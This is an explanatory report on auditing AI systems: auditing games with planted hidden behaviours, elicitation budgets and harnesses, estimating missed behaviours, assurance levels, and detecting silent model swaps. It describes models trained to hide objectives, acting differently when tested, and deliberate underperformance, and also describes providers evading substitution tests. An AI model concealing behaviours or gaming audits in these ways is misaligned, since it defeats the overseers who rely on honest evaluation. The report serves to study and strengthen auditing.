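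A tool can help find behaviours that an investigator is unlikely to ask about. In one example, a model had a planted behaviour of giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. When the tool made the model write the user's message, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated researchers from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

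Success depended heavily on how the team had trained the models. The agent found the behaviour in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest kind of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, averaged over the tools. On the hardest kind, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Tools that used the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, but reduced it by almost 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. The human game suggests that access helps more than this, but its successful teams could read training data, which is much easier to interpret than activations. The AuditBench agent also struggled to guess correctly from the clues it found. The results therefore show how well one agent used its tools, and a skilled person might do better with the same access.

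The best tools treat the model as a black box, but many customers could not use them because a public chat website usually doesn't let users write the start of the model's reply or remove the conversation format. An auditor with an ordinary account would be closer to the 35.5 per cent in the first row.

The Petri conversations helped the agent find some behaviours but made others harder to find. In 41 of 64 runs with the conversations, the agent recognised a model that agreed with users' mistakes, compared with 17 without them. But in only 37 of 64 runs with them did it find a model that withheld information to protect animals, compared with 60 without them. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern dramatic opportunities for sabotage, and the agent spent its time on the suspicions they raised instead of exploring for itself.

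The success rates also overstate how well the agent would do in a real audit. The agent was counted as right if any of its ten guesses was right, but a real auditor with ten suspicions would have no answer sheet to check them against. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than those that emerge by accident. Every behaviour in AuditBench is a tendency, so the results are little evidence of how well an agent would find a hidden skill, such as one in chemistry.

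| Method | Access needed | What it can find | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks invented by a model | Queries | Abilities and failures that fit into one written exchange | Lu and colleagues found 1,330 new tasks, 92 per cent of them valid, but did not test for planted abilities |
| Exploratory agents | Queries, and ideally the real software around the model | Behaviours that develop over a conversation | Mixed results on planted behaviours, according to Sheshadri and colleagues |
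| Expert red-teaming | From queries to training data | Problems that the experts can recognise | Three of four human teams found a planted objective |
| Grouped usage | The provider's logs | Uses that many people have already tried | Auditing games do not test it, because their models have no real users |
| Comparison of outputs | Queries to both versions | Changes in the answers to shared questions | It has shown differences on chosen tasks and traits, which is weaker than finding a planted change |
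| Comparison of internals | Weights of both versions | Traces of further training | An agent inferred the subject of narrow fine-tuning better than by questioning |

An auditor with only an ordinary account could start with invented tasks and exploratory agents, then have an expert follow up the strangest results. If the provider cooperates, grouped usage data is a useful addition because it depends least on what the auditor can imagine.

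### From an odd behaviour to a dangerous ability

In a standard Petri audit, the auditor makes up the results of any tools that the target uses, and no real code runs. Suppose the target tries to break into a simulated bank and the auditor replies that the attack succeeded. The transcript shows that the target was willing to try, but it is no evidence that the target could break into a real bank.

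If a chatbot gives detailed instructions for growing a dangerous microbe to a user who claims to be a teacher, its safeguards have failed, whether or not the instructions are correct. To show that the chatbot has a dangerous ability, the auditor would also need specialists to check the instructions under secure conditions and judge whether a novice would get further with them than with existing sources. The provider can repair the safeguard without waiting for the specialists.

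The auditor should report findings about behaviour, such as "The chatbot attempted a cyberattack in 12 of 200 simulated conversations", separately from findings about ability, such as "The chatbot broke into a test network built to resemble a bank's". The first could call for better training and the second for restrictions on who may use the system.

Auditors also need to take care when publishing hazardous findings, because a prompt that proves the problem could help somebody repeat it. *ProbeLLM* recommends keeping the most harmful prompts private and publishing summaries of the kinds of failure. An auditor could publish the type of harm, the number of successful attempts and whether the provider has fixed the fault, and give the full transcripts only to the provider and the regulator. Outsiders couldn't then check the result, so a second team with secure access should repeat the test before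 anyone relies on it.

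## What it means when an audit finds nothing

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot to break into 50 simulated office networks, and it fails every time. There are three possible explanations:

- The chatbot lacks the ability.
- The chatbot has the ability, but the test did not bring it out. The auditor may have given it too little time, or no way to run code.
- The search never reached the ability. The chatbot may be hopeless at attacking office networks but good at attacking the computers that control factories.

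An auditor can't directly observe that a system lacks an ability. Absence becomes the most likely explanation for finding nothing only after a wide search and a serious effort to elicit the ability. An auditor who finds no hacking ability, for example, can check the test by running it on a system that has already broken into similar networks. If that system fails too, the test is probably at fault. In auditing games, researchers apply the same idea by planting a behaviour in a model and checking whether auditors find it.

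### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, which are programs that pass the game to the model and send back its moves. The results are in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

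With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

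The best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. These scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is nearly as large when both harnesses use the maximum. At that setting, the better elicitation also cost less, at about $17,000 with the Provider Adapter compared with $26,000 with the Standard harness.

If skill at these games were dangerous and a rule restricted any system scoring above 80 per cent, an auditor using the Standard harness would have cleared Astra and one using the Provider Adapter would have restricted it, at every effort setting.

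ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies because it gives them all the same interface. A safety auditor instead needs to find out what a determined user could get the system to do, so the auditor should use the strongest harness that such a user could obtain or build.

Problems arise when people compare scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison between Astra's score of 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Astra used the Provider Adapter harness, while Sol used the Standard one. TNW had itself published the comparison without mentioning this difference. The harness probably accounted for some of the apparent progress, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had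 already reported that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled Sol's scores.

### One attempt or many

The number of attempts and the budget for each also affect the result. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none.

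Epoch AI, the research organisation where Adamczewski works, also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Astra settled five of the 68 across all the attempts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the total cost at over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the fixed-budget run.

Two of the five gave way in only one of three attempts. If a model has a one-in-three chance of success on each attempt, a single attempt will miss the ability two times out of three, and five independent attempts will still miss it about 13 per cent of the time. An auditor who allows one attempt per task could badly underestimate what a persistent attacker would achieve.

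Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and settled none of them. It might have lacked the ability, or it might have found a valid argument but been unable to write it in Lean, the required programming language, which lets a computer check each step of a proof. Epoch AI mentions an earlier 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines to express in Lean. An auditor can similarly miss a capability by marking a correct attack plan as a failure because the system put it in the wrong file format.

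These null results also went out of date quickly. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among the over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Epoch AI counts solutions from anyone, so this doesn't show that Astra could have found them. But a reader who concluded in September that the unsolved problems were beyond AI would have had to reconsider within two months.

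### More computing power, tools and fine-tuning

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports how much scores rise with computing power. The researchers gave models far more tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows how much average scores rose between the usual token budget and the larger one.

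| Test | Usual budget per attempt | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
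| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two tests varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. On 71 hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt, so even that limit was too low to measure the most they could do.

Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks. A budget that was adequate for last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's. An auditor who keeps the same small budget every year to make results comparable may miss much of the progress. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing old and new models over the same wide range of budgets.

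On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it did not. Auditors should match the feedback to the misuse they have in mind, because a hacker can see at once whether an attack has worked, but somebody following a recipe for a poison might not find out for days. When the model received no feedback, the team counted its best answer, and solve rates on most tests fell if only the first or last one counted. A user who can't recognise the right answer among ten will therefore get less from the model than its best-answer score suggests.

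A model with tools can show abilities that it doesn't show in a plain chat window. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, it wrote its own software for each game, including a maze solver. An auditor testing for hacking should provide a command line and the usual security programs, because an attacker would provide them too.

Fine-tuning can remove a model's habit of refusing, or teach it the format a test requires. The auditor trains a copy on worked examples and then tests it on new tasks. The examples must not contain the knowledge the auditor is testing for, or the training may create the ability it was meant to reveal. Outsiders can often fine-tune a model whose weights are published, so leaving out this step would understate the risk. For a model that customers can't fine-tune, the result shows what might happen if somebody stole the weights.

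Models may act differently when they recognise a test, so even an auditor with a generous budget cannot be sure of having seen everything a system can do.

### Reporting the effort

*Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers describe AI abilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is really only a claim about a test set-up unless it describes the elicitation. An auditor who reports a null result should therefore state:

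- the snapshot, its settings and which safeguards were active
- the harness, the tools and any fine-tuning
- the budget for each attempt, and how much the attempts really used
- the number of attempts, the feedback after each one, and whether a single success counted as a pass
- the hours that specialists spent improving the prompts and tools.

Planned and actual spending can differ. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when Adamczewski and Bloom ran their test, so their software used an older model's prices. Attempts recorded as reaching the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. The researchers recalculated the costs and removed one solution, which had cost $405, from the fixed-budget score. The software had also shown Astra a larger remaining budget than it had, which may have changed how it paced its work.

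The auditor should also report the score at several budgets, so that readers can see whether it was still rising. McFadyen and colleagues measure this by comparing the score y at the full budget with the score at half of it:

growth = (y(full) − y(half)) / log₁₀ 2.

Growth is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a system solves 40 per cent of tasks with 5 million tokens and 43 per cent with 10 million, the growth is 3 / log₁₀(2), or about 10 points. The team treats anything below 1 point as weak growth. A flat curve makes it less likely that a larger token budget would change the result, but a different harness or better tools still might.

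### Estimating what the search missed

Elicitation can't reveal a capability if the auditor never tries a task that uses it. But the results of a search contain some information about what it missed. The mathematician I. J. Good published a way to use this information in 1953. He and Alan Turing had worked on the problem while trying to break German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War.

Suppose an auditor draws 2,000 prompts at random from a large collection and sorts the chatbot's answers into types of behaviour. Some types appear hundreds of times, and 12 appear only once. If many types have appeared only once, many others probably have not appeared yet.

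To make this precise, let pᵢ be the chance that a random probe shows behaviour type i. The chance that exactly one of n probes shows it is n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Adding this up over all types gives the expected number of types seen once, F₁:

E(F₁) = n × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1).

Now consider the chance that the last of the n probes shows a new type. For type i, the first n − 1 probes must miss it and the last must show it, which has probability pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Adding this up over all types gives the same sum as before, without the n in front. The chance of a new type on the last probe is therefore E(F₁)/n, and the Good–Turing estimate uses the number the auditor actually saw:

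F₁/n = 12/2,000 = 0.6 per cent.

The auditor wants the chance that the next probe will reveal a new type, which is very slightly lower than the estimate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so it hardly matters after 2,000 probes. Random variation matters more, because the auditor could easily have seen 8 or 16 types exactly once instead of 12, which would have made the estimate 0.4 or 0.8 per cent instead of 0.6.

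At 0.6 per cent, the auditor would need about 170 more probes, on average, to find a new type. If 300 types had appeared only once, the estimate would be 15 per cent, and stopping would be hard to justify. If no type had appeared only once, the estimate would be zero. That would be too optimistic, just as it would be to estimate a failure rate of zero because a test found no failures, which is why the rule of three is needed in that case.

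The computer scientist Marcel Böhme brought this idea to software testing in *STADS* (2018). A fuzzer is a program that feeds large numbers of generated inputs to other software to find bugs. Böhme compared fuzzing to the way an ecologist catches animals and records their species. As *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains, a species can be any property of an input the tester wants to track, such as which part of the code it reaches. The Good–Turing estimate then gives the chance that the next input will belong to a new species, which helps the tester decide whether to continue.

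The estimate applies only to probes from the same source. If all 2,000 probes were in English and written by ordinary users, it doesn't cover questions in Welsh or prompts from a skilled attacker. An AI auditor who wants to know what users will encounter therefore has to draw probes that resemble real use. A fuzzer's inputs don't need to resemble ordinary use, because fuzzing is meant to find bugs even in rarely used parts of a program.

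The estimate also doesn't account for severity. It counts formatting lists oddly the same as giving a recipe for a nerve agent. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) uses a version that counts only "interesting" items, which an auditor could adapt to count only dangerous behaviours. But there would be so few of these that the estimate would be very uncertain.

The auditor also has to decide which behaviours belong to the same type. Treating all bad medical advice as one type, rather than having a separate type for each drug, would produce fewer types seen only once and so a lower estimate. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests counting a failure as new if the developer's existing fixes would not prevent it.

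Their main aim is to let testers check the estimate as often as they like without the risk of stopping at a lucky moment. Li and colleagues adapt the betting method that Chugg and colleagues used to test fairness. If the claim under test is that the chance of a new failure is still at least u, each probe multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ(u − N),

where λ is again the stake, and N is 1 if the probe reveals a new failure and 0 otherwise. A large gain is evidence that the chance has fallen below u. It falls as testing goes on, so the method combines many bets that start at different times.

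The team tested the method on records of real coding sessions with AI agents. It gave tighter upper bounds than Good–Turing, with or without a correction for repeated checks. The method can also account for a known difference between the tested tasks and real use, and for mistakes by an AI judge. But it assumes that the pattern of use stays fixed, which may not hold for long once a system is on the market.

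### Four levels of assurance

How much a null result means also depends on the auditor's access. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and give cost estimates that they describe as loose.

| Level | Access | Duration | Estimated cost | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the company's documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
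| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; wider documents and interviews | Months or longer | $1 million or more | Careless safety work; cherry-picked test results; differences between policy and practice | Problems in anything not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves several parties |
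| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in established cryptography |

A high level does not imply a good result, since an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. The first entry in the last column matters most for null results, because an AAL-1 audit can miss abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, which may well include the most dangerous ones. At AAL-2, the auditor has time for much more red-teaming and can look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming.

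In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that AAL-1 was achievable immediately and that early pilots had taken place. They forecast that AAL-2 would be ready by early to mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027. All three forecasts depended on further investment.

The date for AAL-2 has passed without a well-known public example of a completed audit at that level, although a developer may have commissioned one privately. AVERI, the organisation Brundage set up to promote such audits, was still planning its pilots when he announced it in *The Launch of AVERI*. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident had some features of an AAL-2 audit but was much shorter and narrower.

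Early 2027 looks like an optimistic date for AAL-3. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September might eventually have the necessary access, but AAL-3 also requires that someone other than the audited company pay the auditor. Under the Illinois Act, developers will still be paying their own auditors in 2028.

### Wording a null finding

Brundage and colleagues give an example of an AAL-1 conclusion in which the auditor, after three weeks of testing through an API (a software connection to the model), found "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This sensibly reports what the auditor found without claiming that the system is incapable of such assistance. But readers also need to know which attacks the auditor tried, how many attempts the system had and how often it would have to succeed to count as reliable.

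People often apply a result to a system or task it didn't cover. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, mentions companies that advertised their legal research tools as free of "hallucinations" (invented information) on the basis of the tools' design. Researchers later found hallucinations in more than 17 per cent of queries. Reynolds argues that evidence from one study supports a claim about another situation only if the two match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or if further evidence covers the difference. Auditors who find nothing should therefore state all five.

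In the case of the 50 office networks, an auditor might be tempted to write:

> The chatbot cannot carry out cyberattacks.

With some invented details, a well-worded finding would be:

> From 2 to 20 November 2026, the audit team tested one snapshot of the chatbot, with its filters switched off, on 50 simulated office networks. The chatbot had a command line, standard security tools, and five attempts at each network with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. It did not break into any of the networks. On similar networks and with the same resources, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. It completed more steps of the attacks as its token budget increased, so it might succeed with a larger one. The team did not fine-tune the model or test industrial control systems, so it has no findings about either.

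## Checking that the audited system is the one being served

An auditor can name the tested snapshot in the report, but readers also need to know whether customers are getting that snapshot, with the same prompt and filters. Auditors can look for changes from outside by comparing the system's answers over time, and they can ask the provider for technical proof of what it is running.

### What can change under one name

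A provider can alter nearly every part of a deployed system and keep its name.

| Part of the system | Example of a change | Possible effect on a chatbot that passed a weapons test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training to make the chatbot friendlier | It refuses less often |
| Numerical precision | Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 (quantisation) to save money | Its answers change slightly and may get worse |
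| System prompt | A new instruction to help chemistry students | It answers questions that it used to decline |
| Filters | A higher threshold for blocking a question | More risky questions reach the model |
| Routing | Sending short questions to a smaller model | Some users get a model that the auditor did not test |
| Tools | Adding web search | It finds recipes that it never learned in training |

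Some changes are accidental or unauthorised. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. Nobody detected the faults for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In the same year, rogue employees or a bad update changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok on three occasions.

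### Aliases and snapshots

An auditor should test a snapshot where possible, because an alias can point to a different model the next day. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered a model under the alias "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) traced that alias through ten documented releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek listed the releases in its public notes, so a careful customer could have followed them. But if an audit report gave the alias without a date, readers could not tell which release the auditor had tested.

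A model's behaviour can change even when its identifier stays the same. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked language models how much to invest in start-ups that had the same business plan but different founders. Of four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available a year later under the same name and by the same route. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but only about four-fifths as strongly as before. Facchini distinguishes "version drift", in which the provider changes how it runs the same model, from "product drift", in which it replaces or withdraws the model. In both cases the customer's software uses the same name, and the customer cannot tell from the answer that anything has changed.

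### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall examined how much the public can learn about such changes. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change notes and safety evaluations. They applied it to nine companies that sell access to their own models, and used four further questions for seven hosts, which run models made by others.

| What the company does | Companies (of nine) |
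|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in its model names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a way to keep using one fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Lists the snapshot that each alias currently points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1, in part |
| Lets outsiders match an answer to the evaluation of the model that produced it | 0 |

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request a dated snapshot such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the report does not say which snapshot produced which results.

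Anthropic earned the partial mark. It states in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it evaluated the final released snapshot, but some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a sensible way to look for danger, but not all of those figures describe the released model.

Change notes are a weak substitute. Eight of the nine companies publish them, mostly to announce new models and prices. Fewer than half of the nine describe changes in the behaviour of existing models (Abraham and Bucknall count four in their text and three in the score beside it). None of the seven companies with both a chatbot and a service for software developers discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses, so an auditor who tests the developers' version can't be sure that the result applies to the chatbot.

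Hosts also differ in how they serve the same model. Microsoft's Azure switches on content filters that OpenAI's own service does not have. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI states the numerical precision at which it runs each model. An audit of a model on one host therefore does not cover the model on other hosts, even if the name is identical.

One person scored all the companies. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score independently, and a second rater might have judged some borderline cases differently. The scorecard also covers only what outsiders can see. A company with a low score may keep excellent private records, which a regulator with the power to demand documents could use to link an evaluation to a product.

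### Terms that restrict testing

A company's contract may restrict customers from testing its model themselves. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine companies as restricting benchmarking, or testing a model to compare its performance. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly, prohibiting use for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which they could plausibly apply to benchmarking.

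The count of six may overstate the problem for university researchers who have no competing product. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns, but OpenAI is a direct rival. Researchers who depend on ordinary accounts may still avoid testing because the provider could apply the clause to them. A contracted auditor can negotiate permission to test and publish. For those without a contract, Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking.

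### Comparing two samples of answers

The basic method for detecting a change from outside has four steps:

1. On the day of the audit, send the system a fixed set of prompts several times and save the answers.
2. Send the same prompts again later, with the same settings.
3. Calculate how much the two sets of answers differ.
4. Raise an alarm if the difference is larger than chance would normally produce.

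Two services running the same model may give differently worded answers even with random word choice switched off, so the auditor can't simply check whether the answers are identical. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to commercial services with the randomness off and ran the same models on their own computers. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

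In an early study, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences in how the models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, object that the method needs thousands of queries and that the study compared explicitly different versions. The study therefore showed how much behaviour can change between versions, but not that a provider had changed a snapshot that was supposed to stay fixed.

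Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the comparison into a formal test. Suppose the auditor has N old answers, a, and N new ones, b. The difference between the two samples is

D = [Σ k(a, a′) + Σ k(b, b′)] / [N(N − 1)] − 2 Σ k(a, b) / N².

Here k measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token. It is zero if the answers respond to different prompts. The first two sums compare each answer with the others in its own sample, and the last compares old answers with new ones. If the system has not changed, answers should resemble each other as much across the samples as within them, so D should be close to zero.

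As an illustration, suppose a chatbot gives one-word answers to a single question. On the day of the audit it says "yes" eight times out of ten, and a month later four times out of ten. Two different old answers match in 58 of 90 comparisons, two different new ones in 42 of 90, and an old and a new one in 44 of 100. The result is

D = 58/90 + 42/90 − 2 × 44/100 ≈ 0.23.

To test whether 0.23 is unusual, the auditor repeatedly shuffles all 20 answers, deals them into two groups of ten and recalculates D. About 17 per cent of shuffles give a D of at least 0.23, so ten answers to one question are too few to show a change at the usual 5 per cent error rate.

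Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each side. With those 250 answers per side, the test had a median sensitivity of 77.4 per cent to changes such as quantisation and watermarking (hiding a statistical pattern in the text to identify its source). It was much less sensitive to a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. It usually detected fine-tuning after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia text.

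In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints, each of which is one provider's service for one model. The providers said that each endpoint ran one of four Llama models. Meta had published the weights of all four, so the researchers could run the originals for comparison. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. Eleven failed, including all those run by Perplexity. Each test cost less than a dollar.

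One Perplexity endpoint differed from the original Llama model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. An unusual software setting can also change the answers, so a failed test does not prove dishonesty or lower quality. Liang co-founded Together AI, which passed every test, but the paper discloses the connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

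### Substitutions that are hard to detect

Cai and colleagues compared several existing methods on harder cases, particularly those in which a provider wants to save money without anyone noticing. One method is to train a classifier to recognise a model by its writing style. In earlier research, such a classifier told different models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy. When Cai and colleagues tested the method on models and their own quantised copies, its accuracy was about 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

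Asking the model to identify itself works no better. Models can often name their family or developer but can rarely give their size or precision, and the provider can use the system prompt to make them claim another identity. Benchmark scores also changed too little to be useful. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2 per cent on a common test of general knowledge, and its quantised copy scored 77.8 per cent.

The test by Gao and colleagues also did worse here than in their own experiments. On smaller models, it detected 8-bit quantisation less than 20 per cent of the time. It worked better on larger models until the provider mixed answers from the original and quantised versions. When only one answer in five came from the quantised version, the test raised an alarm about as often as it would for an honest provider. An auditor should therefore measure the test's sensitivity on deliberately altered models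 before relying on it.

A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Auditors can make this harder by using new prompts and ordinary accounts. But they need to repeat some prompts to measure a trend, so they should keep those prompts private and mix them with other traffic.

### Cheaper methods for frequent checks

Some services reveal the log probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely next tokens. These contain much more information than the one token the model chooses. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the letter "x", request one token in reply and record the log probabilities. They repeat this, average the log probability for each token, and measure how far the averages have moved since an earlier sample.

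The method works only where providers share the numbers. On OpenRouter, a website that gives access to many providers, 23 per cent of the endpoints that responded shared them. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes a one-token check of those models impossible there.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues do without log probabilities by searching for "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. With the randomness switched off, a model normally begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time. At a border input, the first token can vary between runs because of tiny variations in the calculation. Even a slight change to the weights can break the tie, and the model then begins with the same token each time.

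To find border inputs, the auditor sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those whose answers differ. The auditor then collects 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a baseline. Each later check sends each of the five inputs three times, for a total of 15 queries. Several inputs are necessary because an unchanged model that is equally likely to produce either of two tokens will give the same one all three times in a quarter of cases. If the answers to the five inputs are independent, the chance of this on all five is (1/4)^5, or about 1 in 1,000.

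The next table shows how well each method distinguished altered models from unaltered ones. The score is the chance that a method measures a larger difference for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | What the auditor must see | Answers per check | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 250 | 0.67 | $146 |
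| 100 algebra questions | Text | 1,000 | 0.88 | $332 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 10 | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | Text, with the randomness off | 15 | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The border-input result comes from a different set of altered models, so its score is only roughly comparable. The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices. For border inputs, they cover a full check every hour. For the other methods, they cover one answer to each prompt every hour, so a full check takes ten hours to collect. All the models in these experiments were small, with at most 9 billion parameters. Many of the alterations were deliberately tiny, which helps explain why Model Equality Testing scored worse than it had against quantisation.

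Both of the cheaper methods have found apparent changes in commercial services. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints hourly for over four months and identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two would not share details. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues used border inputs to check 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public notes confirmed one, a redirection from one Mistral model to a larger, newer one. The rest are unconfirmed, so it is unclear how many were real.

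Neither method reveals what changed, since a new graphics chip and a new model can both raise an alarm. The methods can also miss the changes that matter most to a safety auditor, because a prompt such as the letter "x" will never trigger a filter for questions about nerve agents. To check whether a filter is still in place, an auditor has to include prompts that it should block.

### False alarms from daily checks

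Suppose an auditor checks 50 endpoints every day with a test that wrongly reports a change 1 per cent of the time. If none of the endpoints changes, the auditor will still receive

50 × 365 × 0.01 ≈ 180

false alarms a year, or about one every two days. The 37 suspected changes found with log probabilities correspond to 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, 50 endpoints would have about 43 real changes a year. Even if the test caught every one, about four alarms out of five would be false.

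The auditor can repeat the test with fresh answers after each alarm. If the errors are independent, both tests will be wrong only once in 10,000 checks, which reduces the false alarms to about two a year. The errors may not be independent, since a busy server could disturb both tests on the same day. The border-input team counted a change only if the answers were stable for at least four days and then stayed different for at least four more. The log-probability team required the difference to exceed its recent average by 12 standard deviations.

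Strict rules like these miss brief changes. A provider that switches to a cheaper model for two hours every evening would never produce four days of altered answers. An auditor who suspects this should compare answers from busy hours with answers from quiet ones instead of raising the daily error rate for every endpoint.

Passing a test for model substitution is weaker evidence than failing one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes tests of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. Model Equality Testing showed that the answers one such service sold as GPT-5 differed from those of the official model. But the paper warns against treating a pass as proof that a service is honest, because the test covers only the sampled answers. For a closed model, a pass shows at most that the answers resemble the auditor's own baseline. If the provider swapped the model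 before the audit began, that baseline would come from the wrong model.

### Content hashes and signed logs

A provider can offer stronger evidence from inside its own systems, such as a content hash, which is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the code, and nobody can feasibly make another file with the same code. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies every version of a model by such a hash and keeps old versions available. An auditor who records the hash can request exactly that version later. None of the other companies in the study offers an equivalent.

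The hash covers only the files that went into it, so a filter that runs elsewhere could change without changing the hash. The auditor also has to trust the host to run the version whose hash it displays. An auditor with a copy of the files can recalculate the hash, but that doesn't show which files produced a particular answer.

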